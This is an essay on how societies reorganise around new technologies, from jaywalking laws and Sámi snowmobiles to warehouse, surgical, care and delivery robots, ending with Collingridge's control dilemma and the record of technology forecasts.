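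At first the police mostly blew whistles at offenders instead of fining them, so that amused bystanders would shame them back to the kerb. This also kept cases away from judges, who might have upheld the common law. With support from the national industry, the ordinance became a model for cities across the country. By 1930 most Americans agreed that busy streets were for vehicles except at crosswalks, although many still crossed wherever they thought it was safe.

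### What "safe" came to mean

In 1910 a safe driver drove slowly enough not to endanger pedestrians, who had every right to be in the road. By 1930 safety depended just as much on pedestrians staying out of it. Given the same 100 collisions between cars and pedestrians, someone who followed the older custom would have blamed the driver for nearly all of them, while someone in 1924, by the proportions that annoyed Cobb, would have blamed the pedestrian for 70 to 90.

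A safety record that counts only the crashes in which the machine was at fault improves whenever lawmakers or newspapers shift blame to other people. Waymo's published comparisons with human drivers avoid this problem by counting injuries regardless of who caused them. But even a count of injuries can mislead. If parents keep their children indoors because the street has become dangerous, the count falls even though the children have lost a place to play.

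The public response to traffic deaths also changed. In the 1920s, bereaved parents dedicated public monuments to children killed in the streets. *When did jaywalking become crime* (2012), a blog post about a review of *Fighting Traffic*, Norton's book on the same history, quotes him as saying that people now treat a child's death under a car as a private loss for the family to grieve.

### Did the campaign cause the change?

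Historians have explained the rise of the car in American cities in other ways. Scott Bottles, who studied Los Angeles, concluded that the public chose cars over mass transport, as consumers choose other goods. Clay McShane gave more weight to city planners and motoring groups who wanted to rebuild cities around the car. Norton adds that cities could not be rebuilt much for cars, and driving could not become widespread, while people still thought of the street as a place for walking and playing.

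Norton's evidence about the campaign is strong. The industry's leaders wrote down what they wanted and why, and events followed in the order his account predicts. Cincinnati voted in November 1923, the accident news service began in the following months, and the press changed its tone within the year. In five large newspapers, Norton counted 119 articles with any form of the word "jaywalker" up to 1922, and 124 uses in 1924 alone. He concedes that papers with large motoring sections may simply have shared their readers' sympathies.

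Pedestrians might have lost the street even without the campaign against jaywalking. Cars were fast and heavy, and people had started to stay out of their way and teach children to look both ways before the campaign began. In Britain pedestrians may still legally cross most roads wherever they like, yet cars took over British streets as well. The campaign therefore probably did more to change the law and who was blamed than to clear the roadway, which fear might have done anyway. Either way, an assessment of the car's safety based on the customs of 1910 would have been out of date by 1930.

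### Steel axes in northern Australia

In a well-known 1952 article, the anthropologist Lauriston Sharp argued that steel axes from Christian missionaries were destroying the whole way of life of the Yir Yoront and neighbouring Aboriginal groups on the west side of Cape York Peninsula in Queensland. He had spent 29 months among them between 1933 and 1935. Taylor (1984), in *Of acts and axes*, sets out Sharp's argument step by step.

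Before the missionaries came, men made and owned the stone axes, but women and young people used them too. The stone came from quarries some 650 kilometres to the south, through a chain of trading partners who exchanged it for spears barbed with stingray spines, usually at large ceremonies. Older men controlled this trade. A woman or young man who needed an axe had to borrow one from an older male relative, and every loan reminded them both of his authority. A myth explained where the axe came from and linked it to one clan.

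The missionaries gave steel axes to anyone they thought deserving, including women and children. Steel was easier to sharpen and lasted longer, so the new axe caused no technical difficulty. But many older men distrusted the missionaries and did not get steel axes, and some had to borrow them from women or younger men. Trading partnerships fell into disorder, which gave men less reason to attend the ceremonies. The steel axe also had no place in the myths that Sharp's informants used to assign objects to clans. Sharp wrote that the axe was "hacking at the supports of the entire cultural system", and predicted that people would abandon their totemic beliefs, the myths that tied each clan to particular places, animals and things.

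Sharp had made predictions that could be checked, and in 1968 Taylor began fieldwork at the Edward River settlement, where some of the people Sharp had studied then lived. Taylor reports in *Goods and Gods* that children and adults could still name their main totems without hesitation. Men still owned the axes, and women still had to borrow them.

People had adapted their beliefs to the new conditions. They added a few sentences to an old myth about a burning hut to explain where white people came from, and identified the Christian God with a figure from their own stories who lived in the sky. Custom had required a family to abandon the dwelling in which somebody died, which was easy with a palm-thatch hut but impractical once the government supplied prefabricated houses. So the residents developed a "house opening", a ceremony with feasting and dances, some from the old initiation rites,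 after which another family could move in.

Other customs did disappear. The settlement held its last initiation ceremony in 1946. Once the store supplied most of their food, people stopped performing the rites meant to make food animals and plants multiply. Taylor also reports widespread alcohol abuse and violence, which had no traditional remedy, but he does not discuss their origins.

Taylor thinks Sharp went wrong by generalising from one clan of about 40 people, for which he had listed more than 220 totems. If the other 25 clans had owned as many, the totems would have formed a catalogue of some 5,000 items that covered nearly everything in the world and left no room for anything new. Taylor never found lists nearly that long, although he did not question members of the same clan. He suggests that the anxiety Sharp saw was a short disturbance while people worked out how to get European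 goods regularly.

The case is weak evidence of what axes did or didn't do, because tobacco, flour, missionaries and settled life arrived in the same decades. Sharp used the axe to stand for all of them. The case is better evidence about forecasting, since a careful observer who was there saw real disruption but misjudged how it would end.

### Snowmobiles and reindeer herders

In the early 1960s, Sámi reindeer herders in northern Finland began to replace skis and reindeer sledges with snowmobiles. Helander reports that the Kaldoaivi district, in the municipality of Utsjoki, was the first to try them for herding and that local herders quickly welcomed the change. Müller-Wille, in *Snowmobile Lapps reindeer herding Finnish Lapland*, writes that adoption there was so fast because the first users were leading herders with strong influence in the reindeer association and the community, and because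 the machines allowed more roundups in a season.

*The Snowmobile Revolution* (1973), by the anthropologist Pertti Pelto, traces how the snowmobile, though useful, pushed people out of reindeer herding among the Skolt Sámi of Sevettijärvi. A snowmobile cost a lot to buy, run and repair, so herders needed cash, and some sold animals to raise it. The noise made the reindeer wilder and harder to manage without a machine. Herders who could not afford one fell behind, and many gave up herding. The average household's herd dropped from about 50 reindeer to about a dozen within a few years. Pelto also wrote about the change with Müller-Wille in *Technological change and its impact in Arctic regions* (1971).

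Nobody forced the herders to buy snowmobiles, but each purchase made it harder for the other herders to do without one, much as in the argument about competing firms. The cause is fairly well established, because Pelto knew the community before the machines arrived and could watch each step of the change. *Changing work patterns of the Skolt Sámi* (Itkonen, 2018) also lists mechanisation among the main causes of change in the herders' work. But the Skolt Sámi had been through another upheaval not long before, when they had to resettle because Finland lost their home territory to the Soviet Union after the Second World War.

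The snowmobile did not have the same effect everywhere. In *Mobile Phone Revolution in the Tundra*, Stammler (2009) notes that "snowmobile revolution" became a standard phrase in the Nordic north after Pelto's work, but argues that snowmobiles did not revolutionise life on the Russian tundra to the same degree. Even in Finland, herding has remained central to Skolt life, from food and clothing to songs, according to Cultural Survival. In *The Steel Dog in the Canadian Arctic*, Hoshang asks whether communities that gave up dog teams for snowmobiles suffered "cultural loss", and treats that question separately from the undoubted changes in how they lived. The distinction is useful because, as Pelto's herders show, a community can keep its values while many of its members lose the work on which those values centred.

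### The plough and women's work

The Danish economist Ester Boserup proposed in 1970 that the plough had shaped ideas about what women should do. Farmers who use hoes and digging sticks need less strength and can work with children nearby. Handling a plough and the animal that pulls it takes more upper-body strength, so men did more of the work in the fields and women more of the work at home. Boserup suggested that people came to see this division as natural and kept it after they left farming.

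In *On the Origins of Gender Roles* (2013), Alberto Alesina, Paola Giuliano and Nathan Nunn tested Ester Boserup's idea that plough farming led societies to see work outside the home as men's work. They used the Ethnographic Atlas, a database of the traditional customs of 1,265 ethnic groups. They linked these groups to present-day populations, mainly through language, and estimated what share of each country's people had ancestors who used the plough. After adjusting for other differences between countries, they found that women's labour force participation was roughly 15 percentage points lower where everyone had such ancestors than where no one did.

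This correlation might arise because societies that already kept women at home were quicker to take up the plough. The researchers therefore used an instrument, something that affected plough use but, they argue, had no other influence on gender roles. Wheat, barley and rye benefit more from ploughing than sorghum and millet do, because farmers have to prepare a lot of land for them in a short time. The instrument was how well the local soil and climate suited each group of crops. Estimates based only on this difference also showed that the plough reduced women's participation, by more than the simple comparison suggested.

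"On the Origins of Gender Roles: Women and the Plough" examines the children of immigrants to the United States, who share one labour market whatever their parents' farming history. Women whose parents came from plough-using societies were less likely to work, which suggests that families pass on beliefs about women's work. The weak point is the assumption that the crops suited to a region affected women's work only through the plough. A cereal that favours the plough might also favour private landownership, which could affect women separately. A history of ploughing also doesn't fix the outcome. Swedish farmers ploughed for centuries, yet Swedish women now have one of the highest employment rates in Europe. Still, if the result is right, a habit that formed around a machine can last long after most people have stopped using it.

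### Household appliances

Manufacturers sold washing machines, vacuum cleaners and gas stoves as ways to save labour. In *More Work for Mother* (1983), the historian Ruth Schwartz Cowan asked why American housewives had so little free time after buying these appliances. In 1974, the sociologist Joann Vanek compared time-use surveys and found that women without paid jobs did about 52 hours of housework a week in the 1920s and about 55 in the 1960s.

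Cowan found that many inventions had replaced the work of other people in the household. Men and boys had chopped wood for the old stove, and the gas stove ended that chore but left women with the cooking. Washing machines made each load easier, but women washed more often because families owned more clothes and expected them to be cleaner. Middle-class housewives who had sent out laundry or employed servants now did that work themselves with machines. As shops stopped delivering, housewives also spent more time driving to them.

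These hours cover only women without jobs, and that group shrank. In 2009, the economist Valerie Ramey estimated that housework by all women of prime working age fell by about 6 hours a week between 1900 and 1965 and by another 12 by 2005, while men's rose by 13 over the whole period. It is hard to say how much of this the appliances caused, because families were also getting smaller and more women were taking jobs. Still, Cowan's point holds for anyone assessing a labour-saving machine. The time it saves on one task is a poor guide to who will do the remaining work, or how much of it people will then expect.

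### The stirrup and the telephone

A persuasive causal argument can still be wrong. In *Medieval Technology and Social Change* (1962), the historian Lynn White argued that the stirrup brought feudalism to western Europe. Stirrups held a rider firmly enough to charge with a lance under his arm and put the weight of the horse behind the blow. Armies needed such riders, but horses and armour were expensive. In White's account, the Frankish ruler Charles Martel therefore seized Church land in the eighth century and granted it to warriors in return for mounted service.

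Historians soon attacked almost every step of White's argument. Peter Sawyer and Rodney Hilton objected in 1963 that his evidence was too thin for his conclusions. Bernard Bachrach argued in 1970 that Frankish graves of the period contain few stirrups, and that Martel's campaigns depended more on sieges and foot soldiers than on cavalry charges. Charging with the lance under the arm seems to have become common only centuries later. The Byzantines and the Avars also had stirrups but did not develop Frankish feudalism. White himself had written that a new device "merely opens a door; it does not compel one to enter", which is more cautious than the argument he is remembered for.

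The telephone became part of everyday life in America without changing it much, according to the sociologist Claude Fischer. His *America Calling* (1992) covers the telephone's spread up to 1940, both nationally and in three northern Californian towns. Americans mostly used it to do more of what they already did, ringing relatives, friends and shops they knew, and Fischer saw little sign that it replaced local ties with distant ones. Users changed the product more than their own habits, since telephone companies had expected serious business calls and for decades discouraged idle chat. However, fewer than half of American households had a telephone in 1940, and its full effect may have come later.

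### The cases that people remember

These examples are not a random sample, because scholars gain little recognition for studying technologies that changed very little. Suppose that 100 technologies become common and 10 of them transform the societies that adopt them. If scholars study all 10 of those and only 10 of the other 90, half of the published cases will show a transformation, which is five times the true share.

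Teachers still assign Sharp's article, and an anthology on the anthropology of religion included it as *Steel axes for stone-age Australians* in 2011, almost sixty years after it was published and decades after Taylor had shown that its main prediction failed. *The revolution of the ax*, an essay on how metal reached stone-using societies, also presents a few steel axes as a good illustration of how technology affects the rest of life. Steel axes illustrate this well because their effects were so striking, but that also makes them a poor guide to the effects of the average tool.

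Forgetting can also bias the record in the opposite direction, because a change can be so complete that later generations don't notice it happened. Norton points out that people today assume streets were always for vehicles, so it seems natural to them that children left. To estimate how often technologies transform a society, researchers would have to choose which technologies to study before knowing their effects, and study them all in the same way. They could, for example, choose every consumer machine that reached half of households in a given century.

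### What robots have in common with the car

These cases are few and were chosen for their contrast, so any pattern is tentative. The best-documented large changes happened where even people who did not adopt the technology had to change how they lived. Pedestrians who never owned a car still had to keep out of its way, and herders on skis could not keep up with neighbours on snowmobiles. Going without a telephone in 1910 was less convenient, but people could still visit their friends. The car also had an organised industry that stood to gain from new rules and could pay to promote them.

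Robotaxis and pavement delivery robots work among people who never chose them, and the companies that run them have a direct interest in how cities write the rules for streets and pavements. A robot vacuum cleaner is closer to the washing machine, because its effects stay mostly within the household that bought it. Factory and warehouse robots resemble the snowmobile in that a firm without them may fall behind its rivals, but few outsiders encounter them.

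Robotaxi operators cannot count on fear to clear the road, as early motorists could. Norton concludes that motorists' most persuasive claim to the road was the physical threat they posed. The Los Angeles ordinance of 1925 gave pedestrians the right to stop traffic by raising a hand where there was no signal, and the *Los Angeles Times* reported that nobody got hurt because nobody believed the cars would stop. Pedestrians can believe that a robotaxi will stop, as in Millard-Ball's crossing game.

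## How workplaces and cities have changed around robots

The four positions also disagree about who adapts when robots arrive. Institutions may reorganise around the machines, as American cities did around the car when they made jaywalking an offence. Or companies may have to change how they build and use robots to suit the people already there. Warehouses, hospitals, nursing homes and some city pavements have now had robots long enough to provide evidence.

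### Amazon's warehouses

Workers in older Amazon warehouses walk along the shelves to collect orders, while those in robotic warehouses stand at a station and pick items from shelves that machines bring to them. Someone assessing the robot would check whether it could hit a worker or drop its load, but could get a good result without learning much about how the new job affects workers' wrists and backs.

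Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran (2025), in *Lucy and the Chocolate Factory*, studied injury records from 141 Amazon warehouses between 2016 and 2020. Robotic warehouses had 40 percent fewer severe injuries but 77 percent more non-severe ones. According to George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn’t made workers safer* (2025), severe injuries, such as broken bones and bad falls, make an employee miss work. Non-severe injuries include sprains, strains and repetitive-motion problems, after which the employee often moves to lighter duties.

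Suppose a warehouse without robots has 100 severe and 100 non-severe injuries a year. With robots, those percentages would give it 60 severe and 177 non-severe injuries. The total would rise from 200 to 237, although fewer people would be badly hurt. A company that tracked only lost workdays would see a clear improvement.

Burtch and colleagues trace at least part of the rise in minor injuries to a faster pace of work. These injuries rose most sharply in busy periods such as Prime Day and the winter holidays. They also analysed thousands of online posts by Amazon workers. People at robotic sites found the work less exhausting, but some reported having to pick two to three times as many items as workers elsewhere. Managers set the higher targets that the robots made possible, and they could have used some of the time saved to make the job easier.

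Other reports seem to contradict the finding on severe injuries. Marketplace's *Amazon automation could be making some warehouse jobs more dangerous* (2020) reports that an investigation by the news organisation Reveal found a rate of serious injuries over 50 percent higher at Amazon's robotic warehouses. In *Primed for Pain*, the Strategic Organizing Center, a union coalition, also found higher rates at automated sites and suggested that Amazon's emphasis on speed was a cause. OnLabor's *Amazon’s approach to robotics is seriously injuring warehouse workers* gives the coalition's figure for 2019 as 54 percent.

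The likely explanation is that these reports use a broader definition of "serious". In a document from the US Senate's health and labour committee (HELP), an injury is serious if the worker loses time or switches to modified duty. That would include many of the strains that Burtch and colleagues call non-severe. But their two percentages would combine to give a 54 percent rise only if non-severe injuries had been about four times as common as severe ones. If they weren't, the robotic warehouses must also have differed from the rest in some other way.

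### Factories and the towns around them

Factory robots seem to have reduced the milder kinds of injury that rose at Amazon. Gihleb, Giuntella and colleagues (2022), in *Industrial Robots, Workers’ Safety, and Health*, used injury records from about 80,000 American employers a year between 2005 and 2011. They didn't know which workplaces had robots, so they estimated each area's exposure to robots from its mix of industries in 1990 and the number of robots each industry later had nationwide.

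An extra 1.34 robots per 1,000 workers (one standard deviation) reduced injuries by about 1.2 per 100 full-time workers a year, or 16 percent. The reduction was 28 percent within manufacturing. Injuries that kept people off work did not change significantly, so the reduction was mainly in less severe injuries. Areas that later got more robots had not already been getting safer in the late 1990s, which makes it more likely that the robots caused the reduction. VoxDev reports that industrial robots also improved workplace safety in Chinese cities.

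The difference from Amazon may depend on which part of the job the robot takes over. A welding robot does the strenuous task, and the worker moves to something else, whereas a robot that fetches shelves takes over the walking and leaves the worker to repeat the remaining task faster. Gihleb and colleagues found no significant effect on injuries in transport or in retail and wholesale, the sectors closest to warehousing, but their definition of a robot excludes automated storage systems.

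The robots also affected people outside the factories. The same increase in exposure raised deaths from drugs or alcohol by 10.5 percent and days of poor mental health by 14.9 percent, though it had no significant effect on suicides. Gihleb and colleagues think that robots put pressure on jobs and made people afraid of losing them. In Germany, which had more robots per worker, they found less disability and no significant effect on mental health. An assessor who tested the same robot arm in both countries could have missed this difference. Gihleb and colleagues point to earlier research showing that new service jobs in Germany largely made up for the lost factory jobs, and that retrained workers in the most exposed factories were less likely to become unemployed.

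### Trainee surgeons

Surgeons traditionally learn by assisting senior surgeons. In open surgery, the senior surgeon needs an assistant, so trainees start with small tasks and take on larger ones as they improve. With a surgical robot, the surgeon controls the instruments from a console. *Is Robotic Surgery Highlighting Critical Gaps in Resident Training?* (2018) explains that this separates the trainer from the trainee and makes the surgeon less dependent on assistance.

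For *Shadow Learning* (2018), Matt Beane, who studies technology management, spent two years comparing robotic and open surgery at five sites. He also interviewed people about training at 13 leading teaching hospitals. The approved way of learning worked well in open surgery but failed in robotic surgery because trainees had so little to do. Beane told UC Santa Barbara that residents (doctors in specialist training) get "ten to twenty times less practice" in robotic surgery. According to InsideHook's *Med Students Are Not Getting Trained Well in Robotic Surgery*, some had only five or ten minutes at the controls during an operation, and Beane estimated that at most one in five residents at top institutions succeeded.

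The trainees who did succeed used what Beane calls shadow learning. They specialised in robotic surgery early, at the expense of general training. They practised on simulators and watched recorded operations at a stage when their teachers valued work on real patients. They also operated near the limit of their ability with little supervision, although hospital policy required more. Nobody punished or forbade any of this, so in practice the hospitals had relaxed their norms of supervision to accommodate the robot.

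The Conversation's *Young doctors struggle to learn robotic surgery* reports that trainees who didn't learn the technique were all still legally entitled to perform robotic operations when they finished their residencies. Meanwhile, demand was growing fast. Surgeons in the United States performed more than 693,000 robot-assisted operations in 2017, 73 percent more than in 2012. Beane found that shadow learning contributed to a falling supply of experts relative to demand, and to surgeons being too specialised.

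When a hospital tests a surgical robot with its senior surgeons, it is using people who mastered the operation by hand first. Even excellent results from them could be a poor guide to how a surgeon who trained mostly by watching would perform. In terms of the earlier formula, the setting has changed because the surgeons have changed. Beane studied how trainees learned and did not measure what happened to patients, so his work doesn't show that judging newer surgeons by such tests has hurt anyone.

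Hospitals can also change how they teach. CU Anschutz's *Residents build robotic surgery skills* describes a Colorado programme in which residents practise at the console after learning to assist at the bedside. That should help, but the trainees and their teachers are again the ones adapting to the robot.

### Care robots in Japan

Japan expects to be short of 570,000 care workers by 2040, and its government has spent heavily on robots for nursing homes. Studies seem to disagree about whether the robots help.

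In MIT Technology Review's *Inside Japan’s long experiment in automating elder care* (2023), the ethnographer James Wright writes that devices such as Robear, a lifting robot with a teddy bear's face, never became normal in care homes. "The care robots themselves required care," he writes in a passage that Asian Robotics Review quotes. Staff had to move, clean and start up the robots, explain them to residents repeatedly, watch them during use and put them away afterwards. Some homes used a robot once or twice and then left it in storage. A columnist for the Taipei Times (2026) similarly saw Pepper, a humanoid robot, lead an exercise class while a human handler did the same movements beside it.

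The staffing data are more encouraging. *Robots and Labor in the Service Sector* (Eggleston, Iizuka and colleagues, 2026) analysed a 2017 survey of 857 nursing homes, 26 percent of which had robots. Homes that are desperate for staff may be quicker to buy robots, which could bias a simple comparison, so the study used differences in how many robots each prefecture planned to subsidise. It estimates that adopting robots increased the number of care workers by 28 percent and nurses by 39 percent, and made managers less likely to call staff retention a problem. All the extra staff were on non-regular contracts, which are often part-time or temporary and carry fewer benefits.

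These results contradict Wright less than they seem to, because he described how much work a robot creates, while Eggleston and colleagues counted employees and had no data on hours. A home might have more staff because robots made the job bearable and people stayed, or because it needed people to look after the robots. The retention result supports the first explanation, as does the researchers' own 2020 survey of more than 700 managers, over 85 percent of whom agreed that lifting robots eased the physical strain on staff. But managers rarely do the lifting themselves, and Eggleston and colleagues acknowledge that few studies have found that such technology consistently reduces workloads.

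The most common type of robot in the 2017 survey was a monitoring robot, which alerts staff when a resident gets out of bed or falls. It needs far less attention from staff than a humanoid that someone has to wheel out and supervise.

The estimated effect on staffing may also be too large. The average home had 42 care workers, so a 28 percent increase means about 12 more people, which is a lot to attribute to robots subsidized by at most about $1,000 each. Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston, in *Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes*, found a much smaller effect using surveys from 2020 and 2022. According to their summary for the Cato Institute, a home that doubled its monitoring robots from the average of 7.7 had about 1.2 more carers or nurses.

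Residents mostly seem to have benefited. ITIF's *Robot adoption in nursing homes is positively correlated with productivity* (2024), a think tank's summary of the same research, reports 26 percent fewer pressure ulcers and 7 percent fewer falls at night. But the Cato summary reports that mobility robots, which help residents move about on their own, were associated with more falls. The researchers suggest that frail people can run into problems when new technology makes them more mobile. A test of whether the robot holds a resident's weight would not show how much more often she will get up once she has it. It would also miss the shift towards temporary staff, who may not know her well enough to notice that she is unsteady.

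### Which rules cover a robot

A robot in a nursing home answers to different rules from one on the pavement outside. Moe and Andrews divide a city into four kinds of space:

| Space | Example | Main source of rules |
|---|---|---|
| Private interior | Robot vacuum cleaner, surgical robot | Product safety and liability law |
| Semi-public | Security robot in a subway station | The institution that controls access |
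| Streets and pavements | Delivery robot, robotaxi | Traffic and accessibility law, permits |
| Airspace | Delivery drone | The Federal Aviation Administration |

Rules for robots are perhaps clearest in private interiors, because building codes, workplace safety rules and insurance already apply there. But evidence from warehouses and hospitals suggests that clear rules for the machine are not enough. Product safety law can make a manufacturer fix a robot that runs into people, but it doesn't set how many items a warehouse worker must pick per hour or how long a surgical trainee spends at the robot's console.

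The use of robots on city streets is less settled than in workplaces, but the public has more influence over it. Los Angeles, for instance, sets speed limits and weight caps for delivery robots and requires their operators to share data. Cities have less power over drones because federal authority over flight overrides most local rules. They can still regulate noise and landing sites, and Princeton, Texas, has used such powers to set opening hours for a drone delivery hub.

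### Chicago's delivery robots

Mayor Lori Lightfoot introduced Chicago's pilot programme to the city council in 2022, according to CBS News' *Chicago Ald. Daniel La Spata seeks feedback about rolling delivery robots*. The city licensed the first company, Coco, in November 2024, and a second, Serve Robotics, began in September 2025. From the beginning, the transportation department wanted to know whether robots could replace vehicle trips both safely and "without inconveniencing other sidewalk users".

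By that autumn, over 800 people had signed the petition to pause the programme. The petition's author is named as Josh Robertson by CBS News and John Roberts by MyJoyOnline. CBS also attributes to him the remark about instinctively getting out of a robot's way. Because the remark comes from a campaigner rather than a neutral passer-by, it is weaker evidence that a norm is forming.

Both companies then asked to cover all of the 1st Ward, which includes Wicker Park and Logan Square. Daniel La Spata, the ward's alderman, or city council representative, had already temporarily barred Serve from the ward. After a public meeting, he sent residents an online survey. Nearly 83 percent of about 500 respondents strongly disagreed with an expansion, according to Futurism. In February 2026, La Spata announced he would block the expansion, but he let Coco continue in the part of the ward it already served.

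People who answer such a survey mostly have strong feelings, so the share of all residents who object is probably lower than 83 percent. A Serve representative replied that the robots are an option for customers and "not a mandate". That is true for customers, but people walking past the robots can't opt out.

By mid-2026 the robots were banned from two small areas of the city. The pilot will end after May 2027 unless the city council acts. The petitioner says that people often have to step into the street to get past the robots, and that robots behaving erratically at crossings have blocked emergency vehicles. Testing a robot's brakes, or testing it on an empty pavement, would not have revealed either problem.

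### Toronto, San Francisco and Glendale

Toronto's ban came early, while San Francisco restricts robots to less busy areas. In Glendale, near Los Angeles, robots appeared downtown before councillors knew which company owned them. Ardy Kassakhian, now the mayor, saw one in a "stand-off" with an elderly person and raised the matter with the council in March 2026.

Julie Butcher reported in the *Crescenta Valley Weekly* that Serve claimed 20,000 deliveries for 182 local businesses between January 2025 and the council's debate on a moratorium that July. In a city survey of 38 businesses, 13 restaurants said they used the robots and rated their usefulness at 7.5 out of 10. The council voted 3–2 for a citywide pilot instead of a moratorium, with details to follow.

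Serve's representative told the council that 20,000 deliveries meant 20,000 fewer car trips. That would be true only if every delivery replaced a drive by the customer or a courier. Kassakhian, who voted against the pilot, worried that the robots discourage people from leaving home to pick up a meal, and some of those people would have walked.

City staff had recommended a one-year pilot in a limited area with 25 robots per company, which would be 50 robots for two companies. A cap like this keeps the number of robots close to the number the city has studied, so assuming that the setting stays fixed does less harm.

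### Who could refuse

Robots seem to have been kept out or dropped more often where people could refuse them. Toronto's council and a Chicago alderman kept robots off pavements, while warehouse workers and trainee surgeons mostly had to adapt or leave. Japanese care workers had no formal power to block robots, but they were scarce. Care work has about twice as many job offers per applicant as the Japanese economy as a whole, so managers have good reason not to insist on a robot that staff dislike. This may help explain why some robots ended up in storage.

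The cities mostly changed where robots could go and how many there could be. People still had to step aside on pavements where robots were allowed. Rules such as the Los Angeles weight cap affect the machine itself, which is closer to what sociologists mean by mutual shaping. A city can also rule out one type of machine entirely, as Atlanta's council did with armed robots in October 2026 (Ritchie, 2026, *Atlanta City Council halts ‘robots with guns,’ endorses Starbucks boycott*).

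The power to refuse may be only part of the explanation, because these places also differ in how much people already depended on the robots. Toronto banned them before it had many. La Spata stopped an expansion but left an existing service alone, and Glendale's council rejected a moratorium after local restaurants had used the robots for a year and a half. Three cities are too few to establish a pattern, but the restrictions were weaker where robots were more established, as we would expect from Hughes's idea of momentum. Like the historical cases, this comparison probably leaves out places where little happened.

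Chicago's 2027 decision on the pilot will be a better test. By then, some of the city's restaurants will have had two and a half years to get used to the robots, and the council will be deciding whether to keep a service that people already use.

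## Can the changes be foreseen, or caught early?

When Chicago's council decides on its delivery robots in 2027, it will know much more about them but may find them harder to refuse. David Collingridge described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, a government can change it easily but does not know what harm it will do. Genus and Stirling quote him in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* on what happens later: "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow".

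The second half of the dilemma describes entrenchment, when so much depends on a technology that changing it is slow and expensive. A city can remove its first hundred robotaxis without much trouble. Removing them later would be harder if the city had closed its night buses, residents had sold their cars and taxi drivers had left the trade, because the city would first have to replace all of these.

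The four positions lead to different expectations about whether the changes can be foreseen or caught early. If assessors could foresee how people will respond to robots, they could allow for it from the start. If they could only catch the change early, the engineers' method of correcting later would still work. If they can do neither, the argument that societies come to depend on robots before anyone reassesses them becomes much stronger.

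### Keeping decisions correctable

Collingridge did not expect better forecasts to solve the problem. He wanted governments to choose technologies whose mistakes they could correct cheaply. According to Genus and Stirling, his advice included keeping alternatives available, preferring many small units to a few large ones, and avoiding high fixed costs when nobody knows what a correction would cost. He called the cost of applying a remedy to a mistaken decision its control cost. As a rough rule,

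cost of a mistake = harm per year × (years to notice + years to correct) + control cost.

Suppose robots cause 40 extra collisions a year in a city, as in the earlier example, and the city takes a year to notice. If it then corrects the mistake in six months, the total is 60 extra collisions. If the robots are entrenched and correction takes four years, the total is 200. Better monitoring shortens the time it takes to notice the mistake, but not the time it takes to correct it.

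Collingridge's warning signs of an inflexible technology were long lead times, large units, heavy capital investment and dependence on special infrastructure. Nuclear power had all of them. A robotaxi fleet could become entrenched even though it looks flexible by comparison, with small cars that use ordinary roads and can stop operating overnight. Collingridge's signs describe the machines, but this entrenchment would come from what the city gave up when the fleet arrived.

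Forecasts can help cause the changes they predict. Collingridge described a "hedging circle" among electricity planners, who assumed high growth in demand and built power stations to be safe. Consumers adjusted to the plentiful supply by using more electricity, so the forecast came true. A transport department could likewise make its own forecast come true if it cut evening buses because it expected people to use robotaxis.

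Collingridge wanted decisions to come from groups that share power and can each veto a proposal. Genus and Stirling point out that he did not say how to determine who is affected or how to give them influence. For robots on a pavement, the people affected could be everyone who walks there. Giving every group a veto might also keep out robots that would have made the street safer.

### A dilemma with degrees

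People have controlled the risks of some technologies, which the strictest form of the dilemma implies is impossible. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, argues that knowledge and control are both matters of degree. Regulators can often foresee the harm from a new machine if the harm arises in a familiar way, for example from a pollutant they already understand. They can also manage poorly understood risks if a few competent organisations run the technology and build in several layers of protection.

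The article counts nuclear power among its successes, although Collingridge considered it the clearest case of his dilemma. It puts the expected radiation deaths at zero for Three Mile Island and close to zero for Fukushima, but Chernobyl killed about 35 people soon after the accident and will kill an estimated 4,000 through cancer. The article also warns that a low death toll over a few decades cannot prove that the risk of a rare catastrophe is under control.

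By these standards, the direct harm from robotaxis is fairly easy to manage, because regulators understand collisions and one company can update or stop its whole fleet. Changes in pedestrians' habits are much harder to manage, so Collingridge's dilemma is far more severe for societal feedback than for a robot's brakes. The article places risks that depend strongly on people's responses among the most difficult, because behaviour is hard to predict and a government would have to influence thousands of people instead of one operator.

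### The record of forecasts

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, listed 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century. The list included pocket telephones and home computers, but also human hibernation and artificial moons to light large areas at night. *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* reports that more than 55 to 60 percent of these innovations did not arrive in time. If "very likely" meant a chance of at least 80 percent, no more than about 20 of the 100 should have failed to arrive.

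In the published version of the study, Albright (2002) reports that about 80 percent of the forecasts in computing and communication were correct, compared with less than about 50 percent in every other field. He attributes the difference to steady trends in computing, already visible in 1967, of rising capability and falling cost, which the forecasters could extend. Deciding whether a forecast was correct takes judgement. For instance, Kahn and Wiener expected home computers that would "run" the household, and by 2000 many homes had a computer but few had one that did this.

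*The manifold problems of technology forecasting* agrees that technology forecasts are generally far too optimistic, but notes that people underestimated both computers and mobile telephones.

These are forecasts of what engineers will build, and social effects are probably harder to predict. Someone who correctly predicted in 1900 that millions of Americans would own cars might not have predicted jaywalking laws. For *Forecasting the Telephone* (1983), the political scientist Ithiel de Sola Pool and his students collected what people had predicted about the telephone's social effects since its invention in 1876 and compared it with what happened.

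Pool found that the best forecasters understood both the equipment and the market for it. In 1878, when most telephones connected only two places, Alexander Graham Bell told investors that a central office could link homes, shops and factories across a city. But the telephone often had opposing social effects. It helped people move to the suburbs, and it also made skyscrapers practical, because offices no longer had to send every message down by lift. A forecaster could have predicted either effect correctly and still been wrong about whether the city would spread out or grow denser.

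Pool could find only predictions that somebody had recorded, so his study is better evidence about who forecasts well than about how often forecasts come true. In *Forecasting the Internet*, Book and Frontani (2002) built on his work to study predictions about the internet.

### Brooks on driverless cars

In 2017, when hardly anyone had ridden in a driverless car, the roboticist and iRobot co-founder Rodney Brooks published forecasts of how people would behave around these cars. The print version, IEEE Spectrum's *The Big Problem With Self-Driving Cars Is People*, adds that difficulties would appear "months or perhaps years" after the cars came to market. The table scores his main forecasts against events up to late 2026.

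| Forecast | Direction | Size | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| People tease cars that always stop | Right | Unknown | Fits |
| Timid cars cause traffic jams | Right about jams, doubtful about the cause | Probably too high | Fits |
| Pedestrians and drivers feel contempt for the cars | Right for some people | Unknown | Fits |
| Owners use their cars selfishly | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| The public pushes back, perhaps fiercely | Right | Too high for the industry as a whole | Right |
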